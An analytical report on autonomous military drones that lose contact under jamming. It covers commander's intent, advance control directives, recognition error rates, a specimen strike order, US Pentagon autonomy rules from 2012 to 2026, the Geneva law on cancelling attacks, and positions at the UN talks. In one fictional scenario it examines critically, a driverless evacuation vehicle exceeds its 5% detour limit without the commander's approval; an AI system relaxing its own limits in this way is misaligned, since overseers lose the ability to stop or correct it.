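Whether someone is surrendering depends on what they mean by a gesture. Soldiers who want to give up may raise their hands, wave a cloth, or climb out of a vehicle and stand still, but soldiers unloading crates may look much the same. Engineers can train software to detect a posture, but somebody still has to decide what the weapon does in doubtful cases.

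Other changes have no visible sign. A truce, for example, may look like any other lull in the fighting. Doctrine written for people assumes that someone will understand the situation. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, quote the US Marine Corps' position that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation".

A current language model could probably read the order given to the captain at the river and suggest moving to the ford. Understanding an order's purpose is therefore less of an obstacle for machines than it was in 2009. But a commander cannot infer from this how often the model would misjudge a situation if its only information came from a drone's camera and an enemy was trying to deceive it.

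### Key tasks for a jammed drone

One way around the difficulty is to give the machine only the parts of an intent statement that can be translated into instructions for it. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute proposes this for drones that lose contact with their operators because of jamming. American commanders normally include "key tasks" in their intent, the main things the force has to do to reach the end state. Corbett would load these tasks onto the drone before launch, and the drone would fall back on them when the link failed.

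In Corbett's example, a ground unit is looking for enemy equipment to shell, and jamming cuts off its drones soon after launch. Each drone then searches a series of areas in a set order. If its software recognises something on the target list, the drone calculates the object's position and flies back toward its operator until the link returns. It then reports what it found, and people decide whether to fire.

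The drone's instructions are a lost-link plan with a search added. They hardly amount to "commander's intent", because they give the drone no purpose to reason about. But people still decide whether to attack, even under jamming, and the drone needs contact only long enough to send a short report. That report can arrive late. If the drone has to fly 5 km at 60 km/h to regain its link, a vehicle driving at 30 km/h can move 2.5 km in the meantime, and the report goes out of date as ship sightings did for Tomahawk crews. A wrong report can also get people killed, since the artillery fires at whatever coordinates it receives.

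According to Corbett, the necessary technology exists, but no single military drone yet combines all of it.

### Bunker's assessment and a later revision

In May 2020 Robert Bunker, a security scholar who taught at the US Army War College, asked in a paper published by the Association of the United States Army how far armed robots could fit into mission command. The paper's opening, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), describes mission command as "solely meant for human-to-human" use. The association quotes Bunker as explaining that "no military theorists imagined armed robot systems".

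Bunker considered each of the U.S. Army's seven principles. Viher (2020), a Croatian brigadier, explains the reasoning in a review that shares the paper's title. Competence and risk acceptance suit machines, because software can perform a task well and calculate the odds of different outcomes. Mutual trust does not, because it is partly an emotion and comes from shared experience. The other four are a partial fit. A machine can share an understanding of a problem's logic but not of its moral side. It can follow intent, carry out mission orders and show initiative when the problem is mathematically well defined, but it falls further behind people as the situation gets more complicated.

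Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, an Australian study, revised these verdicts upward.

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as a working model of the mission |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
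| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set limits |
| Mutual trust | No | No |

AI improved greatly between the two assessments, so some upward revision is reasonable. But Hepworth and colleagues base theirs largely on a fictional mission they wrote themselves, in which the machine succeeds. The story illustrates how a machine would apply the principles, but it is not evidence that a real machine would follow them.

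The verdicts also depend on what the principles are used for. In the same month as Bunker, Major Curtis Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called the same seven principles a wise approach to using such weapons. The two disagree less than it seems, because Bunker asked whether a machine can do what the principles require of a subordinate, while Michael used them mostly to guide the commander in deciding how much risk to accept and how much freedom to allow. A weapon that works close to a person can rely on that person to interpret the orders, but one that works without oversight needs the mission orders, the intent and the law programmed into it, and sensors good enough to judge the likely harm to civilians. Michael would demand far more testing of the second kind before launch.

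Michael also noticed that a commander giving an order can watch a human subordinate's face and listen to the reply, which seems preferable to "a blinking green light" from a machine.

### Advance control directives

Devitt modelled the advance control directive on the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to state the treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. An advance control directive would state what a commander wants from an autonomous system that will act when nobody can intervene. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and experienced operators, then sign it and take responsibility for the consequences.

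Preparing the directive matters more than signing it. A patient's directive carries more legal weight if it follows repeated, well-informed conversations with doctors, and in Devitt's view a commander who was given only some of the facts cannot be fully responsible for the result. So commanders would first rehearse the mission in simulation, at a speed people can follow. Engineers would slow down a simulated cyber defence, which in reality acts faster than anyone can think, so that the commander could work through each decision. They would speed up months of quiet surveillance by an underwater vehicle so that the few important moments came close together. For a swarm, they would run many simulations quickly and show the commander how the results varied.

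The finished directive would describe:

- the machine and its weaknesses;
- the terrain and weather it can handle;
- the missions it may carry out and their limits;
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for each function;
- what happens if it is damaged;
- the records it must keep for review afterwards.

Orders given in advance should also cover failures to act. Devitt imagines an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission near a stranded boat full of the commander's fellow citizens. Helping them would reveal the vessel's position. A person on board would at least recognise the dilemma, but the vessel will sail past unless somebody anticipated the situation.

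Devitt admits that medical experience is discouraging. Much evidence shows that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness seldom follows the course the patient imagined. Devitt answers that planners can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not change its mind. This makes the machine more predictable, but changing one's mind is sometimes the right response to an unexpected event.

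The comparison fails in two other ways. A relative or doctor can interpret a patient's directive, but nobody is there to interpret the directive of a disconnected weapon. Patients also consent to risks to their own bodies, whereas the people in an engagement area have not consented to the risks they face. Devitt argues only that if a weapon is justified, it should have a directive that others can examine, not that any particular weapon is justified.

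Directives could also move decisions up the hierarchy, because a team of specialists is more likely to work at a headquarters than at the front. Simonetti and Tripodi worry that automation will tempt senior leaders to run battles from a distance and leave junior commanders less discretion. If every limit must be set before launch, the lieutenant who launches the drone may have little say in them.

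### The evacuation vehicle

Devitt introduced the phrase "meaningful human command", but Hepworth and colleagues use it differently, applying it to a machine that acts within a human commander's intent, much as a subordinate officer would. Their fictional mission is a medical evacuation and involves no attack. A soldier is badly wounded and needs surgery, but enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander decides to send the soldier to a field hospital in a driverless ground vehicle.

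The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered track, and a well-hidden path that is steep and slow. The commander chooses the track and gives three instructions by voice. The vehicle should put concealment ahead of speed. It should report at once if its risk of detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the journey time, it should notify the commander with a recommendation. The vehicle repeats the mission back and sets off.

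Dust from the dry track soon makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, adding 2–3% to the journey. It tells the commander, who agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends the commander a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The message reaches the commander when the vehicle is partway round, and the commander approves.

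For a journey of 40 minutes, 5% is two minutes and 7% is two minutes and 48 seconds. Few people would want a wounded soldier to wait at a fallen tree over 48 seconds. But "notify me with a recommendation" could mean at least three things when no message can get through:

| What the commander meant | What the vehicle should do without contact |
|---|---|
| Keep me informed | Take the detour and go on trying to report |
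| Ask me and wait | Stay at the tree until the link returns |
| Never exceed 5% without approval | Find a shorter way, or go back to where the link worked |

Hepworth and colleagues describe the vehicle as seeking guidance, which suggests the second meaning. When the message fails, the vehicle relaxes the limit because the commander's larger aim is to save the soldier. They call this both disciplined initiative and a failsafe, although most failsafes make a machine do less and this one gives it more authority. The captain at the river also could not ask permission, but had to treat the rule about artillery near houses as a ban, whereas the vehicle treated its rule as advice.

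Another gap in the wording is that the 5% rule covers only delays from leaving the route, so a vehicle that followed it literally could crawl along the planned track for hours without notifying anyone. If the slowdown and the detour count together, the delay is already 9–10%. An officer would know what the commander cared about, but orders for a machine need to state, for each limit, whether delays add up, whether the machine may exceed the limit, and what to do if nobody answers.

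### Command without a way to intervene

A critic could say that this kind of command is control in name only. Hepworth and colleagues themselves define meaningful human control as a person overseeing a machine directly, with enough awareness and time to step in. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective supervision of autonomous weapons, with the ability to intervene and deactivate them in time. The commander lost control at the fallen tree by either standard, because the approval came after the vehicle had left the route and a refusal would have come just as late.

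Hepworth and colleagues reply that war often makes this standard impossible to meet. Constant supervision needs a constant link, which the enemy can attack, and slows the machine to human speed, which removes much of the reason for using one. Armies already hold commanders responsible for subordinates they cannot watch, and people always make a chain of decisions before a machine goes into action. Hepworth and colleagues replace intervention with testing and certification, limits on what the machine may do, and records that people can check afterwards.

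This is a good answer to the charge that nobody would be responsible, but it does less to protect anyone the machine is about to harm, because a record doesn't stop an attack. The approach also suits an ambulance better than a weapon. The soldier may die if the evacuation vehicle stops whenever it is unsure, while a weapon that does the same usually misses a chance to hit a target. That can also lead to deaths on the commander's own side, but the case for letting a weapon relax its own limits is much weaker. Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless want to extend their model to all military AI, including weapons.

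Their model still depends heavily on communication, which they list as a requirement three times. Much of it can happen before departure, when the commander learns what the machine can do and the machine repeats the order back. If the commander misses a mistake then, jamming may prevent a later correction.

### Why the area can matter more than the recogniser

The choice of area has a large effect on how many mistakes a disconnected weapon makes. Take an invented recogniser that finds 95% of the targets it looks at and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. Whether one of its alarms is right depends on what else is in the area:

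share of alarms that are right = (0.95 × targets) ÷ (0.95 × targets + 0.02 × other vehicles)

Suppose a weapon searches a district with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are targets. It correctly flags 19 of the targets, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 980 vehicles, or about 20, so about 49% of its alarms are correct. If the commander instead draws the area around a stretch of road where half the vehicles are targets, then with the same error rates, about 98% of its alarms are correct.

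Improving the software helps much less than moving the boundary. In the first district, a recogniser that found every target would raise the share of correct alarms only from 49% to about 51%. Halving the false alarms would raise it to 66%. To reach 98% there, engineers would have to cut the error rate from 2% to about 0.04%.

The small area keeps this advantage only while the traffic stays the same. Suppose it starts with 20 targets and 20 other vehicles, and then civilians begin to drive in:

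| Other vehicles in the area | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 98% |
| 100 | 2 | 90% |
| 200 | 4 | 83% |
| 500 | 10 | 66% |
| 980 | 20 | 49% |

The share of correct alarms also falls if the targets leave. With two targets and 20 other vehicles, it is 83%, and once the last target has gone, every alarm is wrong. Destroying targets has the same effect, so after a group of weapons has destroyed 18 of the 20 targets, its alarms are more likely to be wrong than they were at the start, even if no civilian has moved. Limiting the number of attacks therefore protects people as well as saving ammunition.

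A long search adds to the risk. If the software checks each vehicle ten times and its errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a given vehicle at least once rises from 2% to 18%. The errors probably aren't independent, because the software tends to misidentify the same odd-looking lorry on every check. The true figure would then be lower than 18%.

The 2% is a test result and may not hold in battle. Devitt gives the example of software that identifies cardboard wheels, set out as a decoy, as an enemy truck with 95% confidence. Fog could make it classify every vehicle as a truck. To draw a good boundary, a commander also has to know what is inside it, which takes recent reconnaissance.

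### From written orders to machine tasks

Few commanders will want to write their orders in a formal language, so researchers have tried to make software that can read orders in ordinary language. Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025), in *How a machine can understand the command intent*, built a tool that picks out the relevant information from an intent statement in the commander's own words. It shows the commander its interpretation, as a subordinate does in a backbrief, then turns the intent into a score for comparing plans in simulated battles.

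Platoon commanders from the 11th Airmobile Brigade tried the tool and were pleasantly surprised by how much it understood. They also liked being able to check the result. That is encouraging, but officers can be impressed by a summary and still overlook a mistake in it. And the tool helps with planning, where people can reject a bad plan before anyone acts on it, while a weapon that misreads its order may have nobody left to correct it.

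Researchers know little about how well machines understand orders. According to Hepworth and colleagues, studies of shared understanding between people and robots have measured only the human's understanding, mostly with questionnaires, and researchers have not agreed on what understanding means for a machine. Schadd and colleagues did propose a numerical measure. Corbett notes that software can already extract tasks from written intent, but little of this research deals with military orders.

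Even a low error rate can spoil a whole order, because every part has to be right. Suppose an order has 12 parts and the software translates each one independently:

| Accuracy for each part | Chance that the whole order is right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

A backbrief can catch many of these errors if the software produces it from the tasks the machine will carry out. A backbrief that only rephrases the commander's words can be accurate even when the machine's instructions are wrong.

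### A specimen order and three surprises

The following order is for an imaginary drone that carries two small bombs. The drone belongs to the brigade that sent the captain to the river, and the staff expect to lose contact with it.

> Attack only between 03:00 and 04:00, and only on the marked 3 km of the north road or within 200 metres of it. Attack only tanks and armoured troop carriers of the listed types, with a recognition score of at least 90%. Do not attack anything within 300 metres of the farm or the clinic. Make no more than two attacks. Stop for good if you count more than five vehicles in the area that are not targets, if your position could be wrong by more than 50 metres, or if you receive a recall signal. If contact is lost, continue without relaxing any of these limits. Afterwards, fly to the recovery point and keep all images for review. For the people who approve and review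 the mission, its purpose is to keep enemy armour away from the river until the brigade attacks at 06:00.

At 03:20, nine cars and tractors full of fleeing families turn onto the road. The drone stops when it counts the sixth, as the staff intended, but it would have carried on if there had been only five. The count relies on the same software that picks the targets. If the software mistakes a tractor for a troop carrier, the tractor becomes a possible target and is also left out of the count of civilian vehicles. An enemy who learns about the rule can protect a column of tanks by parking six old cars beside it.

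Suppose instead that a troop carrier stops and its crew climb out with a white cloth. The vehicle is on the list and scores 97%, so the drone bombs it with the crew standing alongside. The staff could have forbidden attacks whenever people are visible outside a vehicle. That rule would protect a surrendering crew, but also one loading ammunition. It is probably still the better rule for a weapon out of contact, but the commander has to accept that some lawful targets will escape.

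In the third case, the two sides agree at 03:30 to stop fighting while they collect their wounded, and the enemy sends armoured troop carriers to collect its own. The brigade transmits the recall signal, but jamming blocks it. Nothing the drone can measure has changed, and the drone may attack for another half hour. The purpose stated at the bottom of the order doesn't help, because the brigade still plans to attack at 06:00.

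The staff could have made the drone's permission expire unless someone renewed it every ten minutes. That would have cut the time in which the drone might break a truce from 30 minutes to ten at most. But it would also have let the enemy disarm the drone by jamming it for ten minutes, and the staff had planned the whole mission around jamming.

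## The rules on weapons that lose contact, 2012 to 2026

The staff who wrote the order for the north road let their drone keep attacking while jammed. An American staff could normally do that only with a type of drone that senior Pentagon officials had approved for such use. The United States has published rules on autonomy in weapons since 2012, and for ten years they included a sentence on lost communications. Most governments have no comparable public rule and rely on the general law of armed conflict, which requires an attacker to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They disagree about how this applies to a weapon that has lost contact.

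### The American sentence of 2012

In November 2012, the Department of Defense issued the first version of its directive on autonomy in weapons. Its rule on lost contact applied to semi-autonomous weapons carried on uncrewed platforms or built into them. Engineers had to design these weapons so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

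A weapon that lost contact could still attack targets an operator had already selected, even if the selection was a mistake. If a pilot had marked a tank before the link failed, the drone could finish the attack, and if an operator had selected a particular formation of tanks, it could attack any of them. But if the marked tank drove into a barn, the drone could not look for another one.

This was a condition for using the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing process, and a weapon that failed to meet it could still go through a stricter process. Three senior officials (the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) had to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it entered service. A company could therefore ask for permission to build a drone that hunted for its own targets under jamming. Once the officials had approved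 a weapon as autonomous, the sentence on lost communications did not apply to it.

The 2012 directive's rule on lost contact also did not cover supervised air defences, which could select incoming targets by themselves, though not people, to protect crewed bases and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. The directive had no separate rule for a supervised weapon that lost contact with its supervisor.

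It is also unclear how well the sentence applied to a drone that is itself the bomb. The directive lists munitions separately from platforms, and a loitering munition such as the Switchblade could count as either.

### What happened to it in 2023

The Department of Defense replaced the directive in January 2023 and dropped the sentence. The new policy section does not mention lost communications. "Communications degradation" and "jamming" appear only in the glossary, as possible causes of a "failure". The 2012 glossary also listed them.

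The deletion drew little attention. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions closely and objected to some changes, including the removal of the word "control" in several places, but did not mention this one. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, called the revisions "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" at a briefing reported by Breaking Defense.

On this point Horowitz was mostly right, because another rule now has much of the same effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode that its makers intend to be autonomous. A drone that starts searching for targets when its link fails has such a mode. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this wording new and explains that any weapon with an autonomous mode now needs the review unless another exemption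 applies. Commanders in the field also need approval to modify a weapon to work this way.

| Case | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails and the drone hits the tank its pilot marked | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
| The link fails and the drone picks a new target | Senior approval | Senior approval |
| An approved autonomous weapon loses its link | May continue within the intended time | May continue within the intended time and area |
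| A supervised defence loses its supervisor | No separate rule | No separate rule |

The revision still had a drawback, because the new exemption depends on what engineers intended, whereas the old sentence was about how they designed the weapon. Suppose a pilot marks a tank, the link fails, and the tracking software switches from the tank to a bus. Nobody intended the drone to choose the bus, so it still counts as semi-autonomous. Under the 2012 wording, a reviewer could have asked the designers to show that this would not happen without a link. The 2023 directive treats such a switch as a failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary adds that this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

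The old sentence also made it clear that testers should cut the link and see what the weapon did. Testers can still infer this, but they have to combine the glossary with the directive's requirement for realistic tests against an enemy who takes countermeasures.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly the Pentagon applies its review. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to Human Rights Watch. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The public therefore has no example of how the reviewers treat a weapon built to search under jamming.

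The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, the waiver could not remove the weapon's legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers and on legal reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

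### Stop, or get an answer

The 2023 directive has a rule that matters a great deal when the link fails. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing".

The 2012 version limited only the time, and it required the weapon to "seek" the operator's input. The new version is stricter because the weapon must "obtain" that input. The driverless evacuation vehicle in the previous section sought guidance about its detour, got no reply and went ahead. A weapon that must obtain an answer can't do that, so if it has no link, the directive allows it only to stop.

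But this applies only when the weapon is about to exceed its limits. Within those limits it may keep attacking without contact, and the directive sets no maximum time or area. Scharre correctly reads the paragraph as ruling out weapons "unbounded in time and geography", but a weapon allowed to attack for nine hours over a whole valley would still count as bounded.

The directive does not specify what a weapon should do if jamming prevents it from determining whether it is inside its area. The sensible reading is that the weapon must stop, as the order for the north road required.

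By definition, an operator-supervised weapon lets people intervene and end an engagement, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and jamming is one of the listed causes of failure. People should therefore still be able to stop the weapon when an enemy is jamming it. A weapon supervised only by radio can't guarantee this, so it arguably should not count as supervised.

Yet the same revision made it easier to supervise weapons from a distance. Scharre explains that under the 2012 version, people had to be in the same place as a supervised defensive weapon, so they could walk over and switch it off if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version lets them supervise it over a network, and lets such weapons defend uncrewed vehicles without senior approval. These exemptions cover only attacks on equipment, such as missiles and aircraft, but that equipment can have people inside it, as the Tornado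 did in 2003.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The memorandum also requires a review every year. CSIS points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

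The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update to the January 2023 version by early December, though the memorandum does not require the update to be public. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should start operating by 1 October 2027.

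Two of the memorandum's requirements can conflict when a weapon loses contact. The memorandum requires AI systems to be designed to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a weapon that is out of contact, so on a strict reading it should stop when the link fails. But the memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. If a drone stops whenever it is jammed, an enemy can disable it by jamming it.

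The drafters were probably thinking more about software suppliers than about jamming. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had taken coercive action earlier in the year against Anthropic, an American AI company, after the company refused to drop contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Whoever rewrites the directive will still have to decide which of the two requirements takes priority when a weapon loses contact.

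Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected a week after the memorandum. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The letter asks six questions and requested answers by 26 June. They cover:

- protection of American troops from autonomous weapons and from AI targeting advice;
- whether adversaries want to use accidents to get American forces expelled from allied countries;
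- how the Pentagon balances speed against enemy manipulation;
- safeguards for civilians in those countries;
- whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory;
- which staff are responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm.

None of them is directly about what a weapon should do when its link fails, though the question about manipulation comes closest. Gallego worries that an enemy could deliberately cause an accident with a hastily fielded weapon. Jamming is one of the easiest ways to interfere with such a weapon. If a jammed weapon starts choosing its own targets, an enemy can decide when and where that happens, perhaps beside an allied unit or a crowded road.

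Supporters of a quick revision argue that the rules can't keep up otherwise. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and claims that competitors use autonomous weapons with little human oversight. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that any policy on AI will be out of date six months later. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less worried than Gallego because he trusted the military to want weapons that work reliably. But he also thought Congress should legislate the human role in decisions to use force.

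Since 2012 the directive has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander could exercise entirely before launch. It does not require a human operator in the loop, since it sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons. A defense official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". A Senate defense bill would use wording similar to the directive's to restrict the planning of attacks with AI. NOTUS notes that the bill does not explain what human judgment would look like either.

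The Pentagon could use a faster revision to restore the 2012 sentence or extend it to supervised weapons, so speed need not weaken the rules. A greater concern is whether anyone will check the results. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing the responsible use of military AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February.

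### The duty to cancel an attack

The law of armed conflict applies far more widely than Pentagon policy, which binds only the Pentagon. The law's most relevant rule for weapons that lose contact is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Ukraine, Russia and China are parties to the treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

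Article 57 applies both before and during an attack. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods so as to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. Once the attack is under way, they must cancel or suspend it if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

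Because the link was down, only the staff's rule about counting vehicles could stop the drone. Somebody at the brigade might otherwise have seen the families fleeing along the north road and called it back.

On one reading, using a weapon that cannot be recalled defeats the duty in Article 57 to cancel an attack. That duty is worth little unless somebody can notice a problem and act on it, and an attacker who launches such a weapon has given up both abilities. An attacker should not be able to escape an obligation by arranging not to see the facts that would trigger it. The wording offers some support for this reading, because the parts of Article 57 on verifying targets and choosing weapons contain the word "feasible", but the part on cancelling an attack does not.

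The other reading is that the duty covers only what is feasible. Armies have always used weapons they could not call back, such as artillery shells, and the treaty does not ban artillery. The Red Cross's own study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, describes the obligation as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. And if nobody can see the target, nothing about it has "become apparent". On this view, an attacker meets the duty beforehand by setting limits on time, place and target that make an unlawful attack unlikely.

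The comparison with artillery is persuasive for short flights and gets weaker with time. Suppose that in some area an event that should stop an attack, such as a column of refugees arriving, happens at random about once every ten hours. The chance of at least one such event while nobody can recall the weapon is:

1 − e^(−time ÷ 10 hours)

| Weapon | Time beyond recall | Chance of such an event |
|---|---|---|
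| FPV drone crossing the last 300 metres under jamming | 11 seconds | 0.03% |
| Artillery shell | 40 seconds | 0.1% |
| Cruise missile | 30 minutes | 5% |
| The north road drone | 1 hour | 10% |
| A loitering munition on a long mission | 9 hours | 59% |

The ten-hour figure is invented, and a real area could be much quieter or much busier. Such events are also more frequent in a larger area. But the ratio between the rows does not depend much on the exact figure. A drone that finishes a marked strike under jamming is about as hard to recall as a shell, and the law has long allowed shells. A nine-hour search is different, because "we could not have known" is a poor excuse for someone who chose to go that long without information.

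The second reading is therefore the better account of the law as armies have practised it, but it requires armies to do more than its supporters sometimes admit. The limits they set before launch must be tight enough to make up for being unable to recall the weapon. Armies also still have a duty to choose weapons carefully, so a unit with a fibre-optic drone that could do the same job and remain under control until impact needs a reason to send one that can't be recalled.

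It also matters why the weapon is out of contact. If an enemy jams the link, the operator cannot cancel the attack. The drone that killed three people at a Zaporizhzhia gas station reportedly had no antenna, so its designers had made cancelling impossible before it took off. A court that excused an attacker whose link was jammed would not have to excuse one who launched a drone built without a link.

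### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, set out its position on autonomous weapons in 2021. It wants states to prohibit weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to attack people. For the rest it proposes a combination of limits:

- target type, for example only objects that are military by nature;
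- duration, area and scale, meaning how long the weapon operates, where, and how many attacks it makes;
- situation, for example only places with no civilians or civilian objects;
- supervision, so that people can step in and deactivate the weapon in time.

Every limit except supervision can work without a communications link, because a commander sets it before launch. If all the limits are compulsory, the proposals rule out nearly any autonomous weapon that attacks after losing contact, including one that searches an empty stretch of desert for radars. If states may choose the limits that fit the situation, a small area and a short time could make up for the lack of supervision.

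The proposals would affect the weapons described earlier very differently. A Harpy would easily meet the limit on target type because it looks for radars, but a nine-hour mission would be hard to justify under the limit on duration. The quadcopters reportedly used near Bakhmut in 2024 attacked soldiers, so the ban on targeting people would rule them out however small their area of operation. The proposals may not cover a drone that finishes a strike on a vehicle its pilot has marked, because the Red Cross is concerned with weapons that select targets themselves.

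If weapons are banned from selecting people as targets, software doesn't have to judge whether a soldier is surrendering. But the ban would not have protected the surrendering crew on the north road, who were standing beside a lawful target of a permitted type. A limit on the situations in which weapons may be used would have mattered more for them.

### The UN talks

Governments agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. A group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017. It decides by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

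In 2023 the group agreed that states must, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The Red Cross had proposed similar limits, but without the words "when necessary" and with a requirement for supervision. The governments then told the group to draft elements of a possible agreement but did not settle whether it would be binding.

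Much of the drafting has focused on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines two words, "judgement" and "control", that different governments prefer. Human Rights Watch reports that the United States has repeatedly objected to "control" in these talks. A Pentagon official said the word was removed from the 2023 directive because it raised questions about what control means and how it differs from judgement.

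A commander who studies a stretch of road, sets a one-hour limit and launches a drone has exercised judgement, but it is much more doubtful that the commander controls the drone once the radio fails. Because the phrase requires both judgement and control, it seems stricter than the American directive. But "context-appropriate" loosens the requirement, since a government can argue that in a jammed area with no civilians, limits set before launch are all the control the context calls for. Negotiators who disagree about supervision can therefore all accept the phrase, which may be why it has lasted.

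The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026. The conference also works by consensus, and any treaty it produced would bind only the states that joined.

By early 2023, more than 70 countries wanted a new treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States opposed one and proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support. Supporters of a treaty have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further consultations, with Russia voting against. States could negotiate a treaty there without consensus, as they did for the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, but the countries with the most advanced weapons did not join that treaty.

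### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine says that a person decides on every strike, and its defence ministry repeated this when it announced the results of its 2026 guidance trial. Ukraine has also endorsed a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI, which is not legally binding. Under the declaration, states should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but it does not explain how to do this when the link is down.

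In press accounts, Kokhanovskyy's story of the test near Bakhmut and Fedorov's statement about Crimea suggest that some Ukrainians have gone further than the official policy, or have tested weapons that would, but they don't change the policy. The policy is also imprecise. "A person decides on the strike" could mean that a pilot marks a particular truck, or that an officer sends a drone to attack whatever military vehicles it finds on a road. The difference matters most under jamming, because in the second case nobody will see the truck before the drone hits it.

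Russia maintains that existing law is sufficient and opposes a new treaty. In papers for the Geneva talks, it accepts that people must keep control of autonomous weapons but holds that each state should choose how. The methods it lists include making systems more reliable, restricting the types of target, limiting the time and area of operation, and intervening to deactivate the systems. A state choosing from this list can meet its own standard with limits set before launch. Russia's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon also excludes ordnance, and a drone that destroys itself on impact could easily count as ordnance. The definition might therefore not cover the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia.

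China's position deals most directly with weapons nobody can stop. In 2018, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features: it is lethal, it works without human control throughout its mission, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns by itself in ways that go beyond what people expect. An acceptable weapon remains under human control, and people can suspend it at any time.

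Very few real weapons would have all five features. A drone that hunts for tanks in a marked area after losing its link is lethal and can't be recalled, but it isn't necessarily indiscriminate, and its software normally doesn't change during a flight. China's ban therefore wouldn't cover it. It wouldn't count as an acceptable weapon either, because nobody can suspend it while the link is down. Armies facing heavy jamming are most likely to want this kind of weapon, which fits neither of China's two categories.
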